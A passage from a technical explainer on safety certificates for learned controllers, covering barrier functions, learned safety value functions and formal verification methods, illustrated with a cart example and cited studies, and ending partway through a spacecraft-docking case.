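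*Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) notes that checking only at the boundary cannot work in discrete time. The state can jump from h = 0.1 to h = −0.1 without being at h = 0.

Suppose the cart's policy updates its action every 0.1 seconds. The equations for one step then show that V falls by at least 6% from each sample to the next, so h = 1 − V satisfies the discrete condition even with a = 0. This condition covers only the sampled moments, but the equations of motion show that the cart also stays clear of the wall between samples. If the policy updates only once a second, V can rise by up to 16% in one step, so the set V ≤ 1 is no longer forward invariant, even though the formula for the action is the same.

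### Does every safe policy have a barrier function?

A converse theorem shows that safety implies the existence of a barrier function. Whether this implication holds depends on which conditions the function must satisfy and where it must satisfy them.

Lyu and colleagues state one such result for a closed set and a locally Lipschitz system without disturbances. The set is forward invariant and locally asymptotically stable if and only if some h satisfies the later condition on an open region containing the set. This h must be positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The theorem doesn't apply to dx/dt = x because the equivalence includes attraction.

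They also prove a version for systems with disturbances, which uses input-to-state safety: a bounded disturbance can push the state out of the safe set by only a bounded amount. The theorem assumes that solutions exist for all time and that the safe set is closed, bounded and separate from the unsafe region. Under these assumptions, the system has a barrier function with an extra term for the disturbance if and only if it is both input-to-state safe and input-to-state stable with respect to the set. Input-to-state stability means that the state returns to the set, up to an error that depends on the size of the disturbance.

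The set does not need to be attractive if the inequality has to hold only on the set itself. Ames and colleagues consider a closed and bounded set h ≥ 0 where the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary. If the closed loop never leaves this set, then h itself satisfies the later condition there for some α. This is because h can fall only at a limited rate on a bounded set and cannot fall at all at the boundary, so an increasing α can bound the fastest fall at every level of h.

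On an unbounded set, the choice of h matters. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, give an example that, with the input set to zero, becomes

dx/dt = xy + 1,  dy/dt = −y,

with the safe set x ≥ 0. At x = 0 the state moves inwards at speed 1, so the system is safe. But the candidate h = x fails. At x = 1 and y = −1,000 it falls at a rate of 999, and a more negative y makes it fall faster still, so no finite α(1) is large enough. The function h = x·e^y describes the same safe set, and its rate of change is e^y, which is always positive. It therefore satisfies even the original condition.

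Mestres and Cortés also identify unbounded sets for which a barrier function must exist. In one case, every run that starts inside the set keeps some positive distance from the boundary, as measured by h. Their proof uses the smallest value of h along the run, which is the safety value W under a named policy with h as the constraint margin. W cannot fall along a run, because at later states the minimum is taken over less of the run. W may have kinks, so they smooth it to obtain a differentiable barrier function.

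In the example dx/dt = −x, every run approaches the boundary, so W is zero at every safe state. Mestres and Cortés show that every safe set that a continuously differentiable function can describe has a barrier function, provided h may be zero inside the set. For more general systems and sets, *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) shows that a safe system may have no barrier function of the usual kind. *On a Strong Robust-Safety Notion for Differential Inclusions* (2022) reports that a general converse needs either extra assumptions or barrier functions that change with time.

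A more general result holds for robustly safe systems, which stay safe even when small disturbances alter their motion. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, proves that every robustly safe ordinary differential equation has a barrier certificate. In Liu's restatement, the theorem requires that the region outside the unsafe set be bounded and that the starting states not touch the unsafe set. Liu reaches a similar result through Lyapunov theory. The set of states that the disturbed system can reach, together with its boundary, is asymptotically stable under any smaller disturbance. This set therefore has a Lyapunov function V, and c − V is a barrier function for a small enough c. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022), in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions*, extend the equivalence to unbounded safe regions and to systems in which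 one starting state can lead to several trajectories.

None of these theorems makes a certificate easy to find. Liu's construction starts from the reachable states, which are often hard to compute, and Ratschan's starts from the states reachable in finite time.

### What a missing certificate means

A negative value of h = 1 − V means only that this certificate doesn't cover the state. The table compares the certificate with what happens under the cart's policy.

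| Start | V | h = 1 − V | Outcome under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 m, at rest | 0.375 | 0.625 | Safe, never closer than 1 m |
| p = 0.5 m, v = −1 m/s | 1.375 | −0.375 | Safe, closest approach 0.23 m |
| p = 0.5 m, v = −2 m/s | 3.375 | −2.375 | Hits the wall |
| p = 3 m, at rest | 6 | −5 | Safe, never closer than 1 m |

Outside the certified region, V doesn't rank states by danger. The start at 3 m has the highest V in the table, but the cart never reaches its target from there, let alone the wall. The third start has a lower V and ends in a collision. V is high at 3 m because the cart is far from its target, and V depends little on whether the cart is on the wall's side or the open side.

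A different certificate covers the start at 3 m. The set with 0 ≤ p ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ p + v ≤ 3 is forward invariant for the same reason as the smaller set with 2 in place of 3. The formula gives accelerations between −5 and 4 m/s² in this set, which is just within the motor's limit. Every state in the set has v ≥ −p, so the distance p satisfies the later barrier condition with α(h) = h, even while the cart approaches the wall.

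Neither certified set contains the other. A cart at 1 m with a velocity of −1.3 m/s has V = 0.845, so the Lyapunov certificate covers it, but p + v is negative, so the other certificate does not. Engineers can combine the two sets, because a run that starts in either one stays there. The combined set still leaves out the start at 0.5 m and −1 m/s, which is safe. A failed search for a certificate may therefore result from a poor choice of function, a domain that is too large or a real danger. A simulated collision, such as the one in the third row, is direct evidence of danger in the model.

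### What the cart's proof assumes

The proof that the cart stays safe whenever V ≤ 1 depends on five assumptions:

- The model is exact, so the real cart has no friction, slope or delay. For discrete-time systems, *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) shows how a bounded model error weakens such a result. If the error can lower h by at most ε per step, the guarantee becomes h ≥ −ε/a. With ε = 0.01 and a = 0.1, the state could reach h = −0.1, which may already be unsafe.
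- The cart starts in the certified set. The policy does not have to bring it there first, and the proof gives no guarantee for a start with V > 1.
- The inequality holds throughout a domain that contains the certified set. For the cart, the bound |u| ≤ 3√V keeps the formula within the motor's limit up to V = 25/9, or about 2.8. Beyond that, the motor may deliver less than the formula asks for, and the calculation of dV/dt may no longer apply.
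- The policy receives the exact state. If the position sensor reads 10 cm too high, the cart settles 0.9 m from the wall instead of 1 m. V then rises when the cart leaves p = 1, which contradicts the inequality in the proof.
- The cart runs exactly the policy in the proof, updated continuously. The separate calculation for updates every 0.1 seconds covers that version too, but further training, rounding of the network's weights or a slower update rate would require a new check.

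## Learning a safety value or barrier function

The cart has two state variables and a simple policy, so an engineer can find its certificates by hand. For a system such as a walking robot, with dozens of state variables and a neural network as its policy, researchers train a second network to supply the safety function. Some train it as a barrier function h and penalise it wherever it breaks a barrier condition. Others train it to approximate the safety value W, using the same methods that reinforcement learning uses to predict future reward. Either way, the trained function is only a candidate until someone proves that it meets the barrier conditions throughout the claimed region.

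### One loss term for each condition

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the network comes closer to meeting its conditions. For a policy that acts in steps, the barrier conditions become three terms:

- Over starting states, the average of max(0, −h(x)). This is positive if h is negative somewhere the system can start.
- Over unsafe states, the average of max(0, h(x)). This is positive if the claimed safe set includes a violation.
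- Over states with h(x) ≥ 0, the average of max(0, (1 − a)h(x) − h(next)). This is positive if h falls too far in one step.

The computer draws a sample of states, adds up the three averages, adjusts the network's weights to lower the sum, and repeats. Without the first term, h = −1 everywhere would have zero loss, because no state would count as safe. Without the third, h could simply equal the constraint margin ℓ.

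A loss of zero on the sample doesn't mean that the conditions hold everywhere. Take h = p for the cart, with a = 1 and a policy that updates every 0.1 seconds. Among states up to 2 m from the wall with speeds up to 1 m/s in either direction, about 1% lead past the wall by the next update. A random sample of 100 states has a 36% chance of missing all of them, in which case the third term is zero even though the candidate is wrong. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that training usually enforces the barrier conditions only on sampled states, so a separate verification step is needed afterward.

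### Searching for violating states

An algorithm can search for bad states instead of waiting for random samples to hit them. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, built such a search into CRABS, which trains the policy, a model of the dynamics and the barrier function together. CRABS aims to avoid violations even during training. It starts with a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and without a dynamics model or earlier data.

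Luo and Ma designed the network so that it meets two of the three conditions whatever its weights are. For a single starting state x₀, they set

h(x) = 1 − log(1 + e^(g(x) − g(x₀))) − B(x).

Here g is the trainable network, and B is a hand-written function that is close to 0 at typical permitted states and above 1 at every unsafe state. At the starting state, h is positive, at about 1 − log 2 = 0.31. At an unsafe state, h is negative because the logarithm is positive and B exceeds 1.

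Training therefore only has to enforce the third condition, that no step leads from h ≥ 0 to h < 0. The model predicts a set of possible next states for each state and action. The algorithm looks for the state with h ≥ 0 whose predicted set contains the lowest value of h, then changes the weights to raise that value. This search has many local optima, so CRABS keeps a group of trial states and moves them by random steps that favour worse violations, rejecting steps that leave the claimed safe set. Because one weight update changes h only slightly, each search starts from the trial states of the previous one.

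The easiest way to remove violations is to shrink the claimed safe set, which would leave the policy little room to explore. Luo and Ma therefore add a penalty wherever h is lower than in the previous round. Each round then has four steps:

1. Collect data inside the set h ≥ 0. The algorithm tries noisy versions of the policy's action and accepts one only if the predicted next states stay in the set. If none qualifies, it uses the policy's own action.
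2. Refit the model to all the data.
3. Retrain h for the current policy and the new model.
4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it consistent with h.

A more accurate model predicts smaller sets of next states. This makes the third condition easier to meet, so the safe set can grow from round to round.

The safety argument assumes that the true next state always lies in the predicted set. In practice, Luo and Ma train several networks and use their average predictions as the set, which they call a heuristic. If all the networks make the same mistake, the true next state can fall outside the set. The search can also miss the worst state. Luo and Ma say they do not aim for an end-to-end formal guarantee.

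The CRABS experiments used four tasks with two to four state variables, based on a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. In three of them, the best rewards lie close to the safety limit. One task rewards the cart for moving far from the centre but ends the run if the pole tilts more than about 11° or the cart goes too far. CRABS had no violations in four runs per task. The four comparison methods had many, with at least 80 unsafe runs even on the two-variable pendulum. However, SAC, a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism, earned more reward than CRABS on both cart tasks.

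Luo and Ma also replaced the trained h with one they designed by hand. This version earned little reward and had many violations, so training h did contribute to the result. The tests provide little evidence about larger systems, for which Luo and Ma found it much harder to learn a sufficiently accurate model.

### Learning the safety value from a Bellman equation

A network can learn the safety value W without separate loss terms. It uses the same relation as the grid method, whose numbers satisfy the following equation once they settle:

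W(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over actions of W(next) }.

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. For a given policy, W(next) under the policy's own action replaces the maximum. A network can learn from this equation one recorded step at a time. Each update calculates the right-hand side from the network's current estimate and moves the left-hand side towards it.

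The equation has wrong solutions as well as the right one. Suppose the cart stands still at its target, 1 m from the wall. Its policy keeps it there, so the next state is the same, and the equation becomes W = min{1, W}. The correct value of 1 satisfies it, but so does any lower number, such as −5. The grid method avoids this problem by starting from W = ℓ, but a network usually starts from random weights.

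Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved the problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. One can interpret γ as the probability that the run continues after the current step. If the run ends, the smallest margin is the present one, ℓ(x). If it continues, the future counts as well. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

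W(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ · min{ ℓ(x), max over actions of W(next) }.

For the cart at rest, this becomes W = (1 − γ) + γ · min{1, W}, whose only solution is W = 1.

The same holds in general because the discounted update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together:

1. Take two estimates that differ by at most d at every state.
2. Their maxima over the next actions also differ by at most d.
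3. Taking the minimum with the same ℓ(x) cannot increase the difference.
4. Multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γd, and the term (1 − γ)ℓ(x) is the same for both.

Repeatedly updating every state therefore converges to a single solution from any starting point, with each round of updates multiplying the error by at most γ. Without discounting, γ is 1, and this argument no longer guarantees convergence.

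### How discounting can hide a certain crash

The solution is unique, but it is no longer the exact safety value. Consider a path on which no action makes any difference. The constraint margin is 1 at every step until a crash, where it is −1 and remains so. The exact safety value is −1 along the whole path. The discounted value one step before the crash is

(1 − γ) · 1 + γ · (−1) = 1 − 2γ.

Two steps before the crash, the discounted value is (1 − γ) + γ(1 − 2γ) = 1 − 2γ², and k steps before, it is 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.9, the value is −0.06 six steps before the crash and +0.04 seven steps before. It is positive at every earlier step too, although the crash is certain.

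The same thing happens to the cart that starts 2 m from the wall at −5 m/s. Its exact safety value under full braking is −0.5 m, so it will crash. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.9, the discounted value is +0.28 m, which wrongly suggests a safety margin of 28 cm. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is −0.41 m, which has the right sign and is much closer to the exact value.

These errors always make the system look safer than it is. The discounted update mixes in the present margin ℓ(x), which is never smaller than W(x), so its exact solution lies between W(x) and ℓ(x). A state with a negative value will still crash, but a state with a positive value may crash too.

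Researchers therefore raise γ towards 1 during training. At γ = 0.99, the value on the forced path has the right sign up to 68 steps before the crash, compared with six at γ = 0.9. A higher γ also slows convergence. The contraction argument guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error after 44 updates at γ = 0.9 and after 459 at γ = 0.99.

Despite this error, the discounted equation made it possible to work on much larger problems. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists 18 state variables for the 2019 work, three times as many as grids have handled in practice. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) still uses the update, combining it with the task reward so that an action with a high reward but a low safety value gets a low score. The resulting policies had almost no violations in tests, but the safe set given by the sign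 of W is correct only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

### Updates that keep the correct sign

A different way of discounting leaves the sign intact. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. A positive factor cannot turn a negative margin into a positive one, so the smallest discounted margin is negative exactly when the system will violate the requirement. In discrete steps, the update is

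W(x) = min{ ℓ(x), γ · max over actions of W(next) }.

It is also a contraction, because the only term that depends on the estimate is multiplied by γ. On the forced path, the value k steps before the crash is −γ^k, which is negative for every k. The table compares the methods for γ = 0.9.

| Position on the path | Exact safety value | Discounted update from 2019 | Discounted margins |
|---|---|---|---|
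| 1 step before the crash | −1 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 6 steps before | −1 | −0.06 | −0.53 |
| 7 steps before | −1 | +0.04 | −0.48 |
| 20 steps before | −1 | +0.76 | −0.12 |
| Margin of 1 forever, no crash | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows a serious drawback of using this value as a margin. Over an infinite horizon, the discounted margins of a safe run shrink towards zero, so every safe state has the value 0, no matter how much room the system has. A network that approximates the value must also distinguish zero from tiny negative numbers, because a crash 50 steps away has a value of only −0.005. Over a fixed horizon, safe states can have positive values, but these shrink as the horizon grows.

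El-Hajj and colleagues tested the update on two small problems. The first uses the cart's equations of motion, and the task is to determine whether the system can reach a target. The trained network closely matched a numerical reference solution, but the system can reach the target from everywhere, so this problem could not test the boundary between reachable and unreachable states. The second problem has such a boundary. In it, a car moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circular region. The network's zero level lined up well with that of an undiscounted reference solution, although the values themselves differed, as expected from the theory.

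Both tests calculated the updates from a known model of the dynamics, so they do not show how well the method learns from experience alone. The proof of convergence covers only exact updates. El-Hajj and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the process converges when a network approximates each result.

Two other papers avoid the sign error in different ways. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost that accumulates along the run. The resulting value is negative exactly at the states from which the system can reach the target set, but its size is a total cost, not a distance. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards from a fixed end time. The exact equation then has only one solution, so discounting is optional, but the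 result does not cover violations after the end time.

λ-Reachability, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps a small sign error but removes the conflict between accuracy and speed. It takes the smallest margin observed over n steps of a recorded run, where n is drawn at random with an average of 1/(1 − λ). With probability δ^n, it also includes in that minimum the network's current estimate for the state reached after those steps. When λ = 0, n is always 1, and the method reduces to the update of Fisac and colleagues with γ = δ.

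A larger λ makes the result more accurate, while δ < 1 ensures convergence. With λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.9, the value on the forced path has the right sign up to 78 steps before the crash, and each update cuts the error to at most 8% of its previous size. The one-step update with γ = 0.99 gives the right sign up to 68 steps before the crash but guarantees only a 1% reduction in error per update. The faster convergence requires longer recordings because the average look-ahead is 100 steps.

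Chen and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation and on hardware. They trained policies to walk on flat and rough ground, then learned each policy's safety value, counting falls and collisions with moving obstacles as failures. Their method located the boundary of the safe set and estimated the margin more accurately than the one-step update with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. They measured accuracy against recordings of limited length, assuming that a robot that is safe at the end of a recording stays safe. They note that this assumption may not hold in practice.

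### An ordinary value function as a barrier

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms predict a sum of rewards, so they cannot learn a minimum over time without modification. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward that works with unmodified algorithms. Each step earns 1 point if the next state is permitted, while a violation earns 0 and ends the run. Let J(x) be the largest discounted sum of points that any policy can earn from state x.

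From a state where some policy can stay safe forever, J is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. Now suppose that every state from which a crash is unavoidable leads to it within H steps. From such a state, J is at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). For H = 10, that is 9.6 points. No state has a value between 9.6 and 100, so any threshold R in this gap separates the two groups, and

h(x) = J(x) − R

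is a control barrier function. From every safe state, some action leads to another safe state, where J is again 100 and h has not fallen.

The wide gap allows for some error in estimating J. If a network's estimate is off by less than ε everywhere, the construction still works for any threshold R between 9.6 + ε and 100 − ε. For H = 10, such a threshold exists as long as ε is below about 45 points. A small average error is not enough, because a large error in a single state can break the condition.

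Tan and colleagues used R = 50, halfway between 0 and 100. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is valid only if unavoidable crashes happen within 68 steps, because J/R − 1 equals 1 − 2γ^k on a path with a certain crash after k steps. The discounted safety value has the same limit for the same reason. The exact J has the same value at every safe state, so h can separate safe from doomed states but cannot rank the safe ones.

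For the main test, Tan and colleagues trained networks on CartPole for two million steps each, with five runs per design. They then sampled states and measured validity, the share of states at which the barrier conditions hold, and coverage, the share with h ≥ 0.

| Design | Mean return (maximum 500) | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 493 | 48% | 77% |
| Output limited to the possible range of J | 500 | 75% | 48% |

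The returns are almost the same, but the plain network violates a barrier condition at about half of the sampled states. Adding a loss term that pulls J towards zero at unsafe states improved validity further. Validity has to be considered together with coverage, since a function that is negative everywhere meets both conditions at every state. Tan and colleagues found that coverage tended to fall as validity rose throughout training.

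They also used each network to supervise a policy that chose actions at random. Whenever the predicted value of an action fell below R, the network's highest-rated action replaced it. Networks with higher validity generally prevented more failures in 100 episodes, but none prevented them all. In similar tests on three simulated walking robots, the networks learned only from recorded data. In two of the three cases, they learned best from recordings of random behaviour, probably because they were later used to evaluate random actions. Without supervision, episodes with random actions usually ended within 30 steps.

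Tan and colleagues describe validity as statistical evidence, not proof. Their method also needs many violations during training if it starts without prior knowledge. CRABS was designed to avoid such violations.

### Barrier terms in the reward

A barrier function can also influence a policy through the reward. The designer subtracts a penalty such as max(0, −dh/dt − α(h)), which is positive whenever the motion breaks the barrier condition. The policy then learns to avoid such motions if the penalty is larger than the reward it gains from them. If a shortcut adds 5 to the return and its penalties subtract 3, the policy with the highest return still takes the shortcut.

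A learned safety value can play the same role. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained one with the discounted update on recordings of extreme driving. Its constraint margin combines the distance to an obstacle with the stability of the car. They converted the value into a cost whose weight the training algorithm adjusts. In simulations and in tests with a real car on slippery ground, their policy reached its goal more often and kept larger margins than the comparison methods. The design does not prevent the trained policy from choosing an unsafe action.

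Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls such policies "safety-informed" to distinguish them from safe ones, and measured the difference in a simulated crowd. A robot had to reach its goal among moving obstacles. Kim trained one policy with an ordinary reward and another with an added barrier term, and tested both with and without a filter that corrects actions at run time. With 20 obstacles and 500 episodes per setting, the collision rates were:

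| Training reward | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| With barrier term | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The barrier term alone lowered the collision rate by 3.8 percentage points. If the episodes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −1 to 8.5 points, so chance could explain it. The filter had a clearer effect, reducing collisions by 8.6 points for the policy with the ordinary reward. With the filter running, the barrier term changed the collision rate by only 1 point, or five episodes in 500.

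Even with both measures, the robot collided in nearly one episode in ten. Kim suggests that the filter sometimes had no permitted action that satisfied the conditions for several obstacles at once, and that the 0.1-second control interval and numerical tolerances added errors.

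## Checking a learned certificate over every state

Zero loss on the training sample does not guarantee that a certificate's conditions hold at other states, as the candidate h = p showed. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained certificates for a docking spacecraft until the loss was zero, then ran a program that searches the whole region for violations. In one setting, their five training runs needed 3 to 10 rounds of training and searching before the program found no violations, so each run had reached zero loss at least twice while violations remained.

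A larger sample doesn't help if it keeps missing the same states. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, trained a barrier function for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, using nine numbers to describe the state to the network. The barrier condition held at 99.97% of random states near the edge of the claimed safe set, but at only 69.6% of states with no rotation, as in hovering flight. The random sample didn't reveal this problem because a random draw almost never has a rotation rate of exactly zero.

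A proof requires a checker, a program that searches for a counterexample, which is a state that violates a given condition. For a policy that acts in steps, the checker searches for a state with h(x) ≥ 0 and h(next) < (1 − a)h(x). If no such state exists, the condition holds throughout the region. A checker is sound if it never reports a proof of a false condition. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. The methods below assume that the state and action fully determine the next state, since random dynamics require different conditions.

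### Grids with a Lipschitz constant

Let s(x) be the slack in a barrier condition, for example dh/dt + α(h), so that the condition holds where s is at least zero. If s has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them, measured as the largest difference in any single variable (the maximum norm). A cell of radius r contains all states within r of its centre, so if the slack at the centre is at least L · r, the condition holds throughout the cell.

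With a Lipschitz constant L = 4 and a cell radius r = 0.01, the certificate condition must hold at each cell centre with a slack of 0.04. A region of width 2 along each axis requires 100 cells per axis, or 10⁴ cells in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. At a million cells per second, the two-dimensional check takes a hundredth of a second and the six-dimensional one takes more than 11 days. Halving the radius halves the required slack, but in six dimensions it multiplies the number of cells by 64.

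The cart shows when a coarse grid is enough. With h = 1 − V and α(h) = h, the slack is

s = e² + v² + (1 − V) = 1 − 0.5e² − ev + 0.5v².

The slack has a Lipschitz constant of 4 on the box |e| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 2, which contains the certified set V ≤ 1. The condition therefore holds throughout a cell of radius 0.05 if the slack at its centre is at least 0.2. The slack is at least 0.58 on the certified set, so it is at least 0.38 at the centre of every cell that touches the set. Checking these centres on a grid of 20 × 40 = 800 cells is enough to prove the condition over the whole set.

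The original condition, dh/dt ≥ 0, has a slack of e² + v², which is zero at the target. No grid can prove the condition there, because the slack near the target shrinks faster than L · r as the cells get smaller. Lyapunov functions have the same problem, since dV/dt must be zero at the target. According to *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), many checks avoid this problem by leaving out a small neighbourhood of the target, but they then prove a weaker statement.

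The grid method needs only a simulator and a Lipschitz constant, but the constant has to be a true upper bound. An estimate from samples could be too low, and the check would then no longer be guaranteed to cover every state. The number of cells also severely limits the method in practice. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) tested a Lipschitz-based method on a population model. With two state variables, the method took a million samples and 86 seconds. With three it had not finished after 12 hours, and with 50 it ran out of memory.

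### Bound propagation with splitting

Bound propagation calculates limits on a function's output over a whole box of states at once. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, computes the lowest and highest possible outputs of each operation from the lowest and highest possible inputs. For a neural network, these limits are computed layer by layer.

The bounds are safe but often loose. Take the cart's

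dV/dt = (3e + v)v + (e + v)(−e − 2v)

on the box where e and v both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −1.52 to 0.48, so it can't rule out that V rises. The true range is −0.72 to −0.32. The calculation treats the two products as independent, although the same e and v appear in both. Cutting the box into 16 pieces, each 0.05 wide, brings every upper bound down to −0.15 or lower, which proves the condition. More refined methods such as CROWN bound each neuron with linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the dependence and reduces the splitting.

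Bhave and Khound used CROWN on a point vehicle that obeys the cart's equations of motion in two directions. They described its state relative to an obstacle with four variables and tested boxes of states at random positions. As the side of the boxes shrank from 0.1 to 0.00125, the share that CROWN could certify rose from 35.1% to 99.6%. Individual points met the condition 99.956% of the time, so even the smallest boxes could not have certified the entire region. Covering the region would take about 10¹⁴ boxes of side 0.00125, and they drew 2,500. Certifying a box proves that the condition holds for every state inside it, but the overall result is a statistical estimate, as Bhave and Khound acknowledge. For the 12-variable quadrotor, they checked only individual states.

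### Mixed-integer programs for ReLU networks

Many policies and certificates use the ReLU function, max(0, z), at each neuron. A neuron is then either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once every neuron's setting is fixed, the whole network is linear. If z lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0, a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 describes the neuron's output y exactly:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·b,  y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

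These inequalities force y = 0 when b = 0 and y = z when b = 1. If the dynamics and the condition are also piecewise linear, the search for a counterexample becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which standard optimisation software can solve.

The method is sound and complete apart from numerical tolerances, but the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with each neuron. In the spacecraft study, the policy has 40 neurons and the certificate has 60. Checking one step of motion uses the certificate twice, before and after the step, so the check involves 160 neurons and about 10⁴⁸ patterns. A solver can rule out most of them in large groups, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

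### Satisfiability solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic on real numbers. For the cart, the solver would check whether any e and v satisfy both V ≤ 1 and s < 0. The answer "unsat" means no such state exists, so the condition holds, while "sat" comes with a counterexample.

Complete procedures exist for polynomial conditions, but their running time can grow extremely fast with the number of variables. Fewer solvers can handle conditions with sines, cosines or exponentials. Of the four solvers that Cao and colleagues used, Z3 and Yices don't support cosines, and dReal supports them only if every variable has finite bounds. dReal can also return "δ-sat", which means a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution. The exact query may have none, so this answer neither proves nor refutes the condition.

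### Sum-of-squares programs

A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative. To prove that s ≥ 0 wherever h ≥ 0, it is enough to find a sum of squares σ such that s − σh is also a sum of squares. For the cart, σ = 1 works because s − h = e² + v².

Software finds a sum-of-squares expression for a polynomial by writing it as wᵀQw, where w lists products of the state variables and Q is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. For a polynomial of degree 2D in n variables, Q has C(n + D, D) rows. At degree 4, Q has 6 rows for two variables, 28 for six and 91 for twelve. At degree 8, it has 1,820 rows for twelve variables.

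In *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) apply this method to policies that are weighted sums of such products. They handle a sine in the dynamics by adding sin x and cos x as state variables, which makes the equations polynomial. For larger systems, they also offer a linear program, which is easier to solve but often needs polynomials of higher degree. Neither version is complete, because some nonnegative polynomials don't have the required form. Rounding errors in the numerical solution can also make an invalid certificate look valid.

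| Method | Systems | Sound? | Complete? | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with Lipschitz constant | Any with a known constant | Yes, if the constant is a true bound | Unless the smallest slack is exactly zero | Cells multiply with each state variable |
| Bound propagation with splitting | Networks and dynamics made of functions with computable bounds | Yes | Unless the smallest slack is exactly zero | Loose bounds force many splits |
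| Mixed-integer program | ReLU networks with piecewise linear dynamics | Yes, apart from numerical tolerances | Yes | On-off patterns double with each neuron |
| SMT solver | Polynomials, in some solvers also sines and exponentials | Yes, for "unsat" | For polynomials | Nonlinear terms and number of variables |
| Sum of squares | Polynomials | Yes, apart from rounding errors | No | Matrix size |

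### Returning counterexamples to training

A counterexample shows where the candidate fails, so training can use it. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes how the two parts fit together: the network learns from samples of the motion, and solver queries that use the full model extend the result to all states. The loop has four steps:

1. Train the certificate, and often the policy with it, until the loss on the current sample is zero or stops falling.
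2. Run the checker on every condition.
3. If it finds a counterexample, add that state and some of its neighbours to the sample and return to step 1.
4. If it proves every condition, stop.

A network can correct its value at a single point and remain wrong all around it, so training also uses points near each counterexample. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, add 20 randomly shifted copies of each counterexample. They work with teams of robots and lines of vehicles, and check each member's conditions separately to keep the queries small. They prove that a certificate carries over to another system without a new check if the members of both systems have the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbours.

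Their checker uses a discrete-time neural model, while the real vehicles move continuously. Zhou and colleagues therefore demand extra slack in the barrier condition:

½T(L_h L_x + L_ḣ)M_x + L_h ε.

The first term accounts for changes during a time step of length T. M_x is the highest speed at which the state can change, and L_x, L_h and L_ḣ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, h and the rate of change of h. The second term accounts for the model error ε. For example, if L_h = 4 and ε = 0.01, this term is 0.04. Because ε is taken to be the largest error on a grid of data points, the extra slack may be too small if the model is less accurate between those points.

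Wang and colleagues use a failed search for a certificate to improve the policy. They loosen all the certificate equations by an amount c and calculate the smallest c that makes them solvable. If c is 0, a certificate exists. Otherwise, the algorithm updates the policy using the gradient of c, to bring the next search closer to finding a certificate, together with the gradient of the reward. Their method found a certified policy on all four test problems. A comparison method that learned the policy without this feedback yielded a certificate on only one, and that certificate proved stability, not safety.

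### Docking a spacecraft with a proof

Mandal and colleagues studied a 12 kg spacecraft docking with another spacecraft in two dimensions. The state consists of two positions and two velocities, and the policy sets two thrusts of up to 1 newton each. The equations of orbital motion are approximately linear close to the target. The spacecraft must also obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches, from about 0.22 m/s when it is 10 m away to 0.20 m/s at the target.

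Policies of different sizes were first trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and each was simulated from 4,000 random starts. Nearly all the policies docked reliably, but safety varied with no clear pattern. Networks with two layers of 16, 32, 64 and 200 neurons each were safe in 30%, 5%, 100% and 92% of runs, respectively. The faster policies took at least 50 steps to dock on average, and a direct proof would need a copy of the network for every step, which is too much for current checkers.

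A certificate replaces the whole run with a condition on a single step. Mandal and colleagues used one function V for both safety and docking, with three requirements:

- V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
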